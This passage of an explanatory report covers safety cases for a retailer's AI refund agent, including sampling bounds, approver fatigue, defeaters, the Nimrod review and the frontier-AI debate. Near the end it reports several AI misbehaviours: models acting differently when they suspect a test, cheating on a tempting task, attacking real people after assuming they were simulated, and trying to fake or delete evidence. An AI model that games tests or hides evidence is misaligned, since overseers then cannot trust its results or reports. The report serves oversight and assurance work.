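which is close to the true 240. Another sample would give a somewhat different figure, but the method has no systematic bias, however bad the judge is. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent with the same two error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points. Random checks by people kept the largest bias below 0.3 points. The sample must include messages that the judge passed. If people review only the 466 flagged messages, they will find the false alarms but none of the 197 that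 the judge missed.

This assumes the human reviewers are correct, which they won't always be. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations. The two reviewers agreed on whether there was a defect in 72 of the conversations, but one flagged 15 and the other 9. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. The retailer could have two people read each sampled message and a third settle their disagreements, though this would still miss errors that both readers overlook.

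### Approvals without scrutiny

The program's verdict of "comply" means that a named employee approved the refund before payment. The employee may have approved it without reading the request, but Rule A exists so that a person considers each large refund.

People who approve agents' actions often miss bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. In a controlled study, a research firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to argue for an automatic alternative. The testers also had less to lose than an employee would, because they were not working on their own projects. The decline is still a reason to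 worry about anyone who approves requests all day. The retailer's staff see about seven large refunds a day between them, so fatigue should be less of a problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect pressure to finish the work as well as habit. The request may also leave out facts the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. At the retailer, a screen that shows only "Refund €640, order 6204" would not reveal that the customer had already received €640 in store credit.

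Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the screen matters. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about simulated requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
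| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

When screens showed more information, people approved fewer bad requests but refused a few more good ones. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests.

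The retailer should therefore keep a copy of what each approver saw, and record when the request was opened as well as when it was approved. Keller approved the camera refund seventeen and a half minutes after the agent proposed it, but she may have had it open for only three seconds. A very short time between opening and approval is good evidence that nobody read the request. Approvers may leave a request open while they do something else, so a long time is only weak evidence of care. A high approval rate is also hard to interpret by itself, since most requests may deserve approval.

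Planted requests give more direct evidence. The retailer could occasionally send its staff refund requests for parcels the warehouse never received, with the payment service disconnected, and count how many they approve. It would have to label these requests in the log so the checking program leaves them out.

Planted requests test the team's general habits, so they can't establish whether Keller examined the camera refund. A second employee could check a random sample of past approved refunds against the order and warehouse records. Any refund that was not due is one the approvers failed to stop. If all the sampled refunds were due, the retailer has evidence that the approved refunds were sound, but the original approvers may still have clicked "approve" without reading the requests.

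## What a clean log says about unchecked actions and later use

The program for Rule A compares every logged refund above €500 with the approvals, so its finding that 585 complied is a simple count. For Rule B, reviewers read only some of the 12,000 messages, and the retailer wants to draw a conclusion about the rest. It may also want to claim that the agent will follow its rules next quarter, for which no records exist yet. A safety case should keep these claims apart because they need different support:

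| Claim | Example | What it needs besides sound records |
|---|---|---|
| About actions that somebody checked | 585 large refunds complied with Rule A | Nothing further |
| About a whole period, from a sample | Few of last quarter's reasons were false | A random sample and a statistical bound |
| About the future | Few of next quarter's reasons will be false | The same, plus grounds for expecting next quarter to resemble the last |

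### What 300 clean messages establish

Suppose reviewers draw 300 of the quarter's 12,000 messages at random and find no false reasons. The simplest estimate is that none of the 12,000 contained a false reason, but the sample could easily be clean even if dozens did.

Let p be the share of messages that are false, and assume for now that reviewers recognise every false one they read. The chance that one randomly chosen message is true is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all true is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a statistician rules out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

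(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 messages the bound is 0.99%, or about 119 of the 12,000. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean messages read | Exact bound | 3/n | False messages there could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 1,140 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 354 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 36 |

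The limit given earlier for a judge with no false alarms in 100 transcripts was 3.6%, higher than the 2.95% here, because it comes from a two-sided interval, which uses 0.025 instead of 0.05. The formula does not account for the fact that reviewers never draw the same message twice. Correcting for this lowers the 119 to 117.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 0.99%, more than 95% of random samples of this size would contain a false message. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.99%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains the difference in a study of self-driving cars. Classical confidence describes how hard a test would be for an unreliable system to pass. Calculating a probability for the failure rate requires Bayesian inference, which starts from an assumption about how likely each rate was before the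 test.

A clean sample can't show that every reason was true. If exactly one of the 12,000 messages were false, reviewers would have to read 11,400 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. The retailer can therefore claim only something like "with 95% confidence, no more than 0.99% of the reasons given last quarter were false", and a named person has to decide whether misleading up to 119 customers is acceptable.

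Real reviewers also miss things. If they catch only 80% of the false reasons they read, each message exposes a false reason with probability 0.8p, and the bound becomes

0.99% / 0.8 ≈ 1.24%

or about 149 messages. The retailer can estimate the 80% by planting false messages, but this estimate is uncertain too. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted messages, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. At 56%, the bound would be about 1.8%, or more than 210 messages.

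The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any false reason. If none of them reads Polish, they may approve every false message in Polish, no matter how many they sample.

### Clustered and rare failures

The calculation requires reviewers to sample messages randomly, with every message equally likely to be selected, and independently, so that drawing one message does not affect which others they draw. The bound still holds if false messages come in clusters, as long as reviewers draw messages one at a time from the whole quarter. It fails if reviewers also draw messages in clusters.

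Suppose a faulty prompt ran for one day out of 90 and gave a false reason to all 133 customers who got refunds that day. A random sample of 300 messages from the whole quarter would include at least one of these about 97% of the time. If the reviewers instead read every message from two randomly chosen days, they would read about 267 messages but have only a 2-in-90 chance (2.2%) of picking the bad day, because each day's messages count as only one observation of a fault that lasts a whole day.

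A low overall rate can also conceal a high rate in a small group. If 240 of the 12,000 customers wrote in Polish, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them. Even if all six messages were clean, the false rate among Polish speakers could still be as high as 39%. The retailer would need a separate, larger sample of this group to estimate its rate usefully.

Sampling is a poor way to look for rare events when even one matters. If one message in the quarter gave away another customer's address, a sample of 300 would include it only 2.5% of the time. Even with ten such messages, the sample would miss all of them more than 75% of the time. The retailer would do better to search all 12,000 messages for addresses that belong to someone else, or to have the enforcement point block those messages before they go out.

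### Why operation alone cannot show a very low failure rate

By the same shortcut, showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p observations without a failure. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need to check 3 million refunds and find no failures. At 12,000 a quarter, this would take more than 62 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in 1993 about safety-critical software, which can be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Strigini returned to the problem with Zhao, Robu and colleagues in a study of self-driving cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They note that showing very low accident rates by road testing alone would require infeasible mileages, and propose adding what engineers know about the car before testing starts.

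Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate (a complete prior distribution), which few people could defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 80% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

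For Rule B, suppose tests of a similar agent justified exactly that belief, and reviewers who miss nothing then find 300 clean messages. The worst distribution puts 80% of the probability at a rate of 0.1% and the other 20% just above the limit *b* that the retailer wants to claim. The confidence that the true rate is at or below *b* is then

C = 0.8 × 0.999^300 / (0.8 × 0.999^300 + 0.2 × (1 − b)^300)

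This reaches 95% when *b* is 0.62%, or about 74 messages, compared with 119 from the sample alone. If the retailer had been only 50% sure at the start, *b* would be 1.08%, or about 129 messages. All of the improvement comes from the prior belief, and the formula gives an equally precise number when that belief is only managers' optimism, so the safety case has to contain the evidence for the belief.

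Extreme claims need a lot of evidence even with prior knowledge. A retailer that began 80% sure that the rate was no higher than one in ten million would still need about 1.7 million clean refunds, or 36 years of them, to be 95% confident that it was no higher than one in a million. The method helps most when the design justifies high confidence. Inspecting the few lines of code that compare a refund with €500 gives an engineer good reason to be confident in that part of Rule A, but nobody can inspect a language model in the same way and conclude that it will tell the truth.

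The quality of the log also limits these methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail either by intervening when a car's planned move is safe or by allowing a dangerous move. It found that if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. An enforcement point can likewise hold a €35 refund that needed no approval or release a €640 refund that did. If the log recorded both as "error", an assessor couldn't tell a short delay from a breach of Rule A.

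### When the system or its users change

Last quarter's results are evidence about next quarter only if the same agent does the same work in similar conditions. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor counts only decisions made by one version of the software in one setting, such as dry urban roads by day. Even then, they call the assumption that the decisions are independent "only approximate, at best", because one moment of driving affects the next.

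Operators may change an agent far more often than once a quarter. If the retailer's engineers edit the prompt every week, the 300 clean messages come from 13 versions, about 23 from each. Those 23 messages show only that a version's false rate is below 12.2%. The retailer can combine all 300 only if it has reason to think the edits did not affect truthfulness.

Some changes can have unexpected effects. If a new order-lookup tool returns "L" for a late parcel, the agent may read this as "lost" and start giving false reasons, even though the model and prompt haven't changed. Changing a rule can also weaken a control. Lowering the approval threshold to €400 sends more requests to the same employees, who may examine each one less carefully.

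Results from before a change may still have some value. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that carry evidence from one version to the next, provided the assessor can support certain assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to support for language models, since a new version can be better at most tasks but worse at explaining refunds. Zhao and colleagues studied how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars during 51 months of testing that included software updates, and used models to estimate how reliability changed over time. Steady improvement would be a reason for optimism about the next update, but not evidence that it works.

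In their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call for a separate argument for each change. The safety case's writer has to show that the agreed change is adequate and that staff have implemented and deployed it correctly. When the retailer removes the retry function that paid three refunds outside the enforcement point, it should therefore show that the new code has no other route to the payment provider and that the old code is no longer running on any server.

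A statistical bound on the agent's failure rate depends on next quarter's customers coming from the same pool as last quarter's. Its users may change in ways that don't show up in its configuration. For example, someone who discovers a phrase that makes the agent declare a parcel lost can use it a hundred times and post it online, and the failure rate could jump overnight.

Forecasting for Rule A is also difficult because the 4 violations and 3 unlogged refunds came from only three incidents: an outage, a Saturday in "observe" mode and a faulty retry function. The log therefore contains very little data about what makes the control fail, even though it records hundreds of large refunds. Next quarter's total will depend mostly on how many such incidents occur and how long each lasts. If they occur independently, three in one quarter is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to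 8.8 per quarter.

Introducing a change gradually can help manage the uncertainty. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a car's developer limits early use and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The retailer could give a new model 100 refunds and have staff read every message before it goes out, so that they catch any false reasons before a customer sees them. If all the reasons were true, the bound would be 2.95%. After 300 clean messages, it would be 0.99%, and the retailer could decide whether that was low enough to let the model handle the rest.

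### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so good test results may not carry over to real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published findings about this on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

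This figure comes from a single test of a single model, and it measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it acted differently as a result. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which two related models were given a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

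Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and stating the wrong purpose moved them in the opposite direction from stating the right one.

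An agent may therefore behave better or worse in use than it does in tests. Anyone relying on test results should measure the same thing in both settings, as OpenAI has begun to do. The retailer would compare the false-reason rate in trials with invented customers to the rate in a random sample of real messages.

Records of real use avoid part of the problem. If the retailer draws its sample after the agent has sent the messages, the agent cannot know which ones reviewers will read. It could still mistake a real customer for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in July 2026 in which a model tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked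 in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund agent lies to an invented customer, the retailer should not dismiss the lie just because the agent may have known the customer was invented.

### Keeping the case current

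Under UL 4600, safety performance indicators warn when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. Each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains how these indicators differ from ordinary evidence, which the developer usually gathers before an assessment.

Lagging indicators measure harm or near misses during use, such as crashes and traffic violations. Leading indicators, such as the rate of sensor faults, may give a warning before harm occurs. When a car enters service, all its indicators should be within their limits, but there is little data for the lagging ones, so confidence in them has to grow with use. If an indicator later crosses its limit, the operator should investigate and correct either the system or the argument, and may have to take the whole fleet off the road in the meantime.

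Wagner and Carlan call the result a "live" safety case. Its claims link to the latest versions of test results and design documents, and software identifies which claims a change affects. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which Carlan co-wrote, proposes a similar system for the most capable general-purpose models and illustrates it with a safety case about cyberattack capabilities.

Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, builds the updating into the software release process. Each safety claim becomes a small data record containing the property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions, a description and the evidence, including a hash of the exact component tested. When developers combine or modify components, rules determine which claims the new version inherits. A gate then compares these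 claims with a written policy and blocks the release if they fall short. In a prototype, the gate blocked versions of a document-answering system that broke the policy.

In such a record, the retailer might state that reviewers found no false reasons in 300 messages from one specific combination of model, prompt and tools. If an engineer edited the prompt, its hash would change, and the gate could block release until reviewers checked a new sample. Comparing hashes would not detect an unannounced change to the model by its supplier, because the retailer has no copy of the model to hash. It also would not detect a change in customers.

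The rules for combining claims also need scrutiny, because a flawed rule can make an automated safety case wrong even when it is fully up to date. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and a rule described as conservative gives the pair the lower score of 0.6. Suppose those scores are the shares of attacks that each model withstands, and the pair succeeds only when both models are right. If the 20% of attacks that fool one model do not overlap with the 40% that fool the other, the pair withstands only 40% of attacks.

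The retailer could start with one indicator for Rule A, the number of refunds above €500 on the payment provider's daily statement that staff cannot match to an earlier approval by a named employee. Rule A covers every large refund, so the threshold is zero and a single unmatched refund would trigger an update. The head of customer operations would suspend large refunds that day, and the safety case's author would reopen the claims that every refund passes the enforcement point and that every large refund has an approval. Both claims would stay marked as unsupported until someone had found the cause and tested the remedy.

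The retailer issues about seven large refunds a day, so an employee could do the matching in a few minutes. Last quarter, the indicator would have flagged the 4 violations, the 11 refunds with no approver's name and probably the 3 unlogged refunds of 17 March. The retailer could then have cancelled the old payment credential on 18 March, nearly two weeks before the quarter ended. But the indicator would miss any refund paid as store credit.

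## How reviewers challenge a safety case

The daily indicator for Rule A misses refunds paid as store credit because its designers were thinking about the payment provider's statement. A reviewer who had no part in the design might ask about store credit first. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. If the defeater is "The agent can pay store credit without an approval," the retailer knows what to check. A doubt such as "The log may be unreliable" is too vague to be useful, because nobody knows what would answer it.

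### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters a central part of *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their method for building and reviewing safety cases. The author first explains in ordinary language why the system has the properties claimed for it. The author and reviewers then look systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the explanation might fail, and record each one with its answer.

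A defeater can have three targets, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) names as follows:

- A **rebutting** defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false.
- An **undermining** defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence.
- An **undercutting** defeater gives a reason why the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

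Bloomfield and Rushby also try to leave as little as possible for undercutting defeaters to attack. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that they prefer mostly deductive arguments, where a claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. For example, "every large refund had an approval" follows from "every large refund is in the log" and "every large refund in the log had an approval". Without the first sub-claim, the conclusion doesn't follow. Including it moves the uncertainty to a statement the retailer can test against the payment provider's records.

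The author can either gather evidence that refutes a defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, which stays in the safety case where readers can see it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, the case is incomplete and its top claim unsupported until the author has refuted or accepted every defeater. New threats can appear after release, so the paper also proposes a way to prioritize defeaters.

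Finding good defeaters takes some imagination. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in their argument templates. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Writing one prompts reviewers to look for evidence that the original author had no reason to collect.

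### Three doubts about the refund agent

A rebutting defeater for the retailer's claim is that the agent paid large refunds as store credit, which never passes through the enforcement point. To answer it, the retailer has to list every credit above €500 on customers' accounts and check whether each was approved beforehand. If there were no such credits, the defeater is refuted for that quarter. One unapproved credit of €600 that nobody handled as an exception would make the top claim false.

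The approvals themselves are open to an undermining defeater. The retailer counts 585 large refunds as compliant because each has the name of an employee on its approval, and it assumes that employees don't share logins. A reviewer might doubt this after noticing that one person approved refunds at 9:00 and 23:00 on the same day. The retailer can compare the approvals with the staff rota. Suppose it finds 9 approvals in the names of people who were off work. Those refunds would become undecidable, and the share that the retailer can show to be compliant would fall to

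576 / 603 = 95.5%

The rota cannot show whether two colleagues shared a login while both were at work. The retailer might accept this residual doubt because both had authority to approve refunds, but it should record that reasoning and the name of the manager who accepted the doubt.

Suppose the log is complete and every refund above €500 has a genuine approval. A customer could still have received more than €500 on the agent's judgement alone, because the agent could have refunded a €900 coat in two payments of €450. This possibility is an undercutting defeater, since it leaves the evidence intact but challenges the conclusion drawn from it. The retailer can test it by adding up the payments for each order. If it finds split refunds, the claim that the agent was governed as intended still holds, because Rule A applies to each refund payment and the agent complied with it. But the argument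 that Rule A is adequate fails, because the rule was supposed to stop the agent from paying large refunds on its own judgement.

A reviewer could fairly easily write a counter-case for this quarter. The enforcement point failed open when the decision service went down, an engineer left it in "observe" mode on a Saturday, and an old credential let three refunds bypass it. The retailer could reply that the head of customer operations reviewed the four known violations within five working days, as the exceptions procedure requires. That reply may not work for the three refunds of 17 March, which nobody noticed until after the quarter ended. If those refunds had no approval and the five days run from payment, the review came too late and the top claim is false. If the five days run from discovery, the claim might still hold. The procedure does not specify which date counts, and it is better for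 the retailer to learn this from a reviewer than in a dispute with a regulator.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known safety case that needed this kind of challenge but did not get it was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

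The Nimrod already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to passages quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

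Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard involving the hot pipes was among them. The company nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete, and they accepted the work. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

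The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concludes in the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Someone who already believes that an aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as an unfinished form rather than a possible fire. Thirty years of flying was evidence that such fires were rare, but it didn't show whether fuel could reach the pipes, which an engineer could have checked by examining the aircraft.

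In a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the Ministry had outsourced the safety case and received a large amount of paperwork saying the aircraft was safe. The document's length probably made the problem worse, since a busy manager is more likely to notice a missing analysis in ten pages than in a thousand.

Most of these failings concern hazards, so they belong to the part of a safety case that justifies the rules. But the same assumption can distort a claim that the rules were applied. A retailer that is sure Rule A worked all quarter will probably treat the 11 approvals without names as a filing problem and report 99.3% compliance. An independent reviewer helps little if they accept the work without establishing what is still unresolved, as QinetiQ did.

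### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest. On this view, engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

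The difference affects where people look. If the retailer asks one analyst to show that employees approved the large refunds, the analyst will probably open the log, compare its 600 large refunds with the approvals and report the 585 matches. If it asks another analyst to find a large refund that nobody approved, the payment provider's statement and the old payment code are more obvious places to start. Both analysts could be honest and competent, but only the second is likely to find the three missing refunds.

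Haddon-Cave proposed a partial remedy: renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They also object to AI researchers' suggestion that reviewers read a risk case alongside a safety case, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This history is a weak argument against having both. A second document that argues the opposite side is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend.

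Defenders of safety cases mainly reply to Leveson that the method can include the search for faults, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters and counter-cases, and that writing out an argument exposes gaps that test results alone would hide. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early framework for AI safety cases, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by researchers. Clymer gives the example of failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. An author who has to connect "we saw no failures" to "the system is safe" will run into this problem, which someone who only reports test scores may miss. Clymer also acknowledges that framing the task as an argument for safety could encourage motivated reasoning.

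These replies show that a safety case can be written without much bias, but not that most authors will write one that way. An author who has to list defeaters can choose ones that are easy to refute, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave techniques for reducing personal and organisational bias outside the scope of their templates. Someone with no financial stake in the result is therefore a better choice than the author to search for defeaters. OpenAI's planned dissent reports would provide some independence because a member of another team would write them, although both teams work for OpenAI.

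Leveson's criticism is weaker against the claim that rules were applied than against the claim that a system is safe. Once the retailer has specified what counts as an unapproved refund, a program tests every large refund the same way, whatever its author hopes to find. Bias can still affect which records someone examines, as with the analyst who looks only at the log.

### Whether confidence can have a number

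A board deciding whether to accept a safety case would like a number, such as "we are 93% confident in the top claim". Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, usually by assigning a confidence level to each piece of evidence and combining the levels according to the structure of the argument.

The results depend heavily on how the method combines them. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the retailer's six sub-claims, and the top claim needs all six. If the sub-claims are independent, the confidence in the top claim is

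0.95^6 ≈ 73.5%

If the sub-claims aren't independent, confidence in the top claim could be anywhere from 70%, if the six possible failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. In the refund case, one fault in the retry function bypassed both the enforcement point and the log, so the sub-claims clearly aren't independent, but nobody knows how strongly they are related. Averaging would be worse. If the reviewer were certain that five sub-claims were true and that the sixth was false because the log was incomplete, the average would be 83%, although the top claim would have no support.

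Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the proposed methods in a 2017 paper and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents had mostly offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, without running controlled experiments or checking the method against past systems. Graydon and Holloway then constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

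One alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to write confidence as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. They call this a Baconian probability, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, although it is not a probability in the usual sense. If the retailer has resolved 8 of 10 defeaters, it writes 8|10. Resolving another increases confidence, but the method does not define by how much. The count also treats serious and trivial doubts alike. The retailer could add ten trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report 18|20, while the doubts about store credit and shared logins remained.

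Bloomfield and colleagues suggest starting with the confidence from a statistical test and then adjusting it for other doubts, such as the possibility that an assumption is wrong. For example, the conservative calculation for Rule B gave 95% confidence that no more than 0.62% of the reasons were false. Suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that the sample left out part of the quarter's messages, and assumes that the result would then be worthless. The confidence falls to

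0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

The calculation is easy, but nothing in the records supports the 10% figure. Bloomfield and colleagues call the method for combining such doubts "very much a research topic" and expect many reviewers to judge instead whether the remaining doubts matter. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

Companies can express likelihoods in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates one severe kind of undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" and rates safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment occurred. Words avoid false precision, but two readers can interpret "somewhat likely" quite differently without realizing it.

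The retailer still needs numbers for the parts of its case that it can count or sample. The 585 compliant refunds out of 603 and the upper limit on false messages are clearly defined results. The retailer should report them next to the unresolved defeaters, without trying to turn the whole argument into a percentage.

### The 2026 dispute over frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for frontier AI but think developers have adopted the term without following enough of the practice. Developers and AI safety researchers tend to write the argument when a model is nearly ready for release, and base it on tests that found no unacceptable behaviour. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Tests confirm the result, but nobody would accept an engine only because it had not failed yet. A comparable case for an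 AI model would include the choice of training data, changes to the training method, monitoring in use and eventual retirement.

Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards thin. Established practice requires a log of hazards, an assessment of how likely and severe each one is, and a person who accepts the remaining risk. Research on frontier AI often considers only catastrophes, which one framework defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. They also found a published argument in which test results appeared directly beneath a claim about cyberattacks, with no explanation of why the results supported it. Kelly had complained about the same fault in older industries.

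Researchers justify safety cases for AI partly by their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues' larger point is that this justification fails if AI developers don't adopt the methods those industries used. The justification was never very strong, given the lack of evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, but methods such as hazard logs may be worth adopting anyway.

The same paper also cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues, whom it cites too, worry that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that testing doesn't end at release. This describes good practice fairly, but the Nimrod shows that experienced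 organisations can fall short of it, so the critics' worry remains reasonable.

Westover (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on 30 November on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The post concerns a proposal under which, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, development stops until the company has answered them.

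According to Westover, nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without agreed principles, under strong commercial pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

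Even a perfect test for dangerous deployments would not satisfy Westover, because someone could steal the training methods of a model that a company never deployed, and because a company that promises to stop later is harder to believe than one that stops now. Westover prefers immediate limits, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

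Like Westover, OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal not yet reached, but it proposes using partial ones in the meantime. A partial case can still do some good if the training run stops when the case fails to convince reviewers. But if executives accept the gaps because the field is young, the case becomes the rubber stamp that Westover expects.

The claim that rules were applied avoids the hardest part of this dispute. To show that an employee approved a €640 refund, the retailer needs evidence about an amount, a name and two times, which auditors have known how to test for decades. It does not have to predict what its language model would do in new circumstances or explain how the model works internally. Even the limits Westover prefers would require claims of this kind. A government that banned the use of recent models for AI research would need a clear definition of "AI research"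 and records of which model did what work and when the company built each model.

Westover's objection does apply if the agent can interfere with its own controls. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models tried to fake or delete evidence. A retailer that gave such a model access to its servers would need an argument about what the model was able and inclined to do before it could rely on the enforcement point and the log. Westover thinks nobody can yet make that kind of argument. The claim about applied rules is therefore easiest to support when the agent has little power over its controls.

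The warning about stamps applies to every company. A board that reads "585 of 603 large refunds had a valid approval" may conclude that the agent is safe, even if the warehouse is full of worn coats. But the logs do supply some of the evidence from actual use that Feakins and colleagues found missing.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

During 2026, METR challenged Anthropic's published arguments about risk several times, with different levels of access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) addressed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This is an objection to Anthropic's argument, and the claim could still be true.

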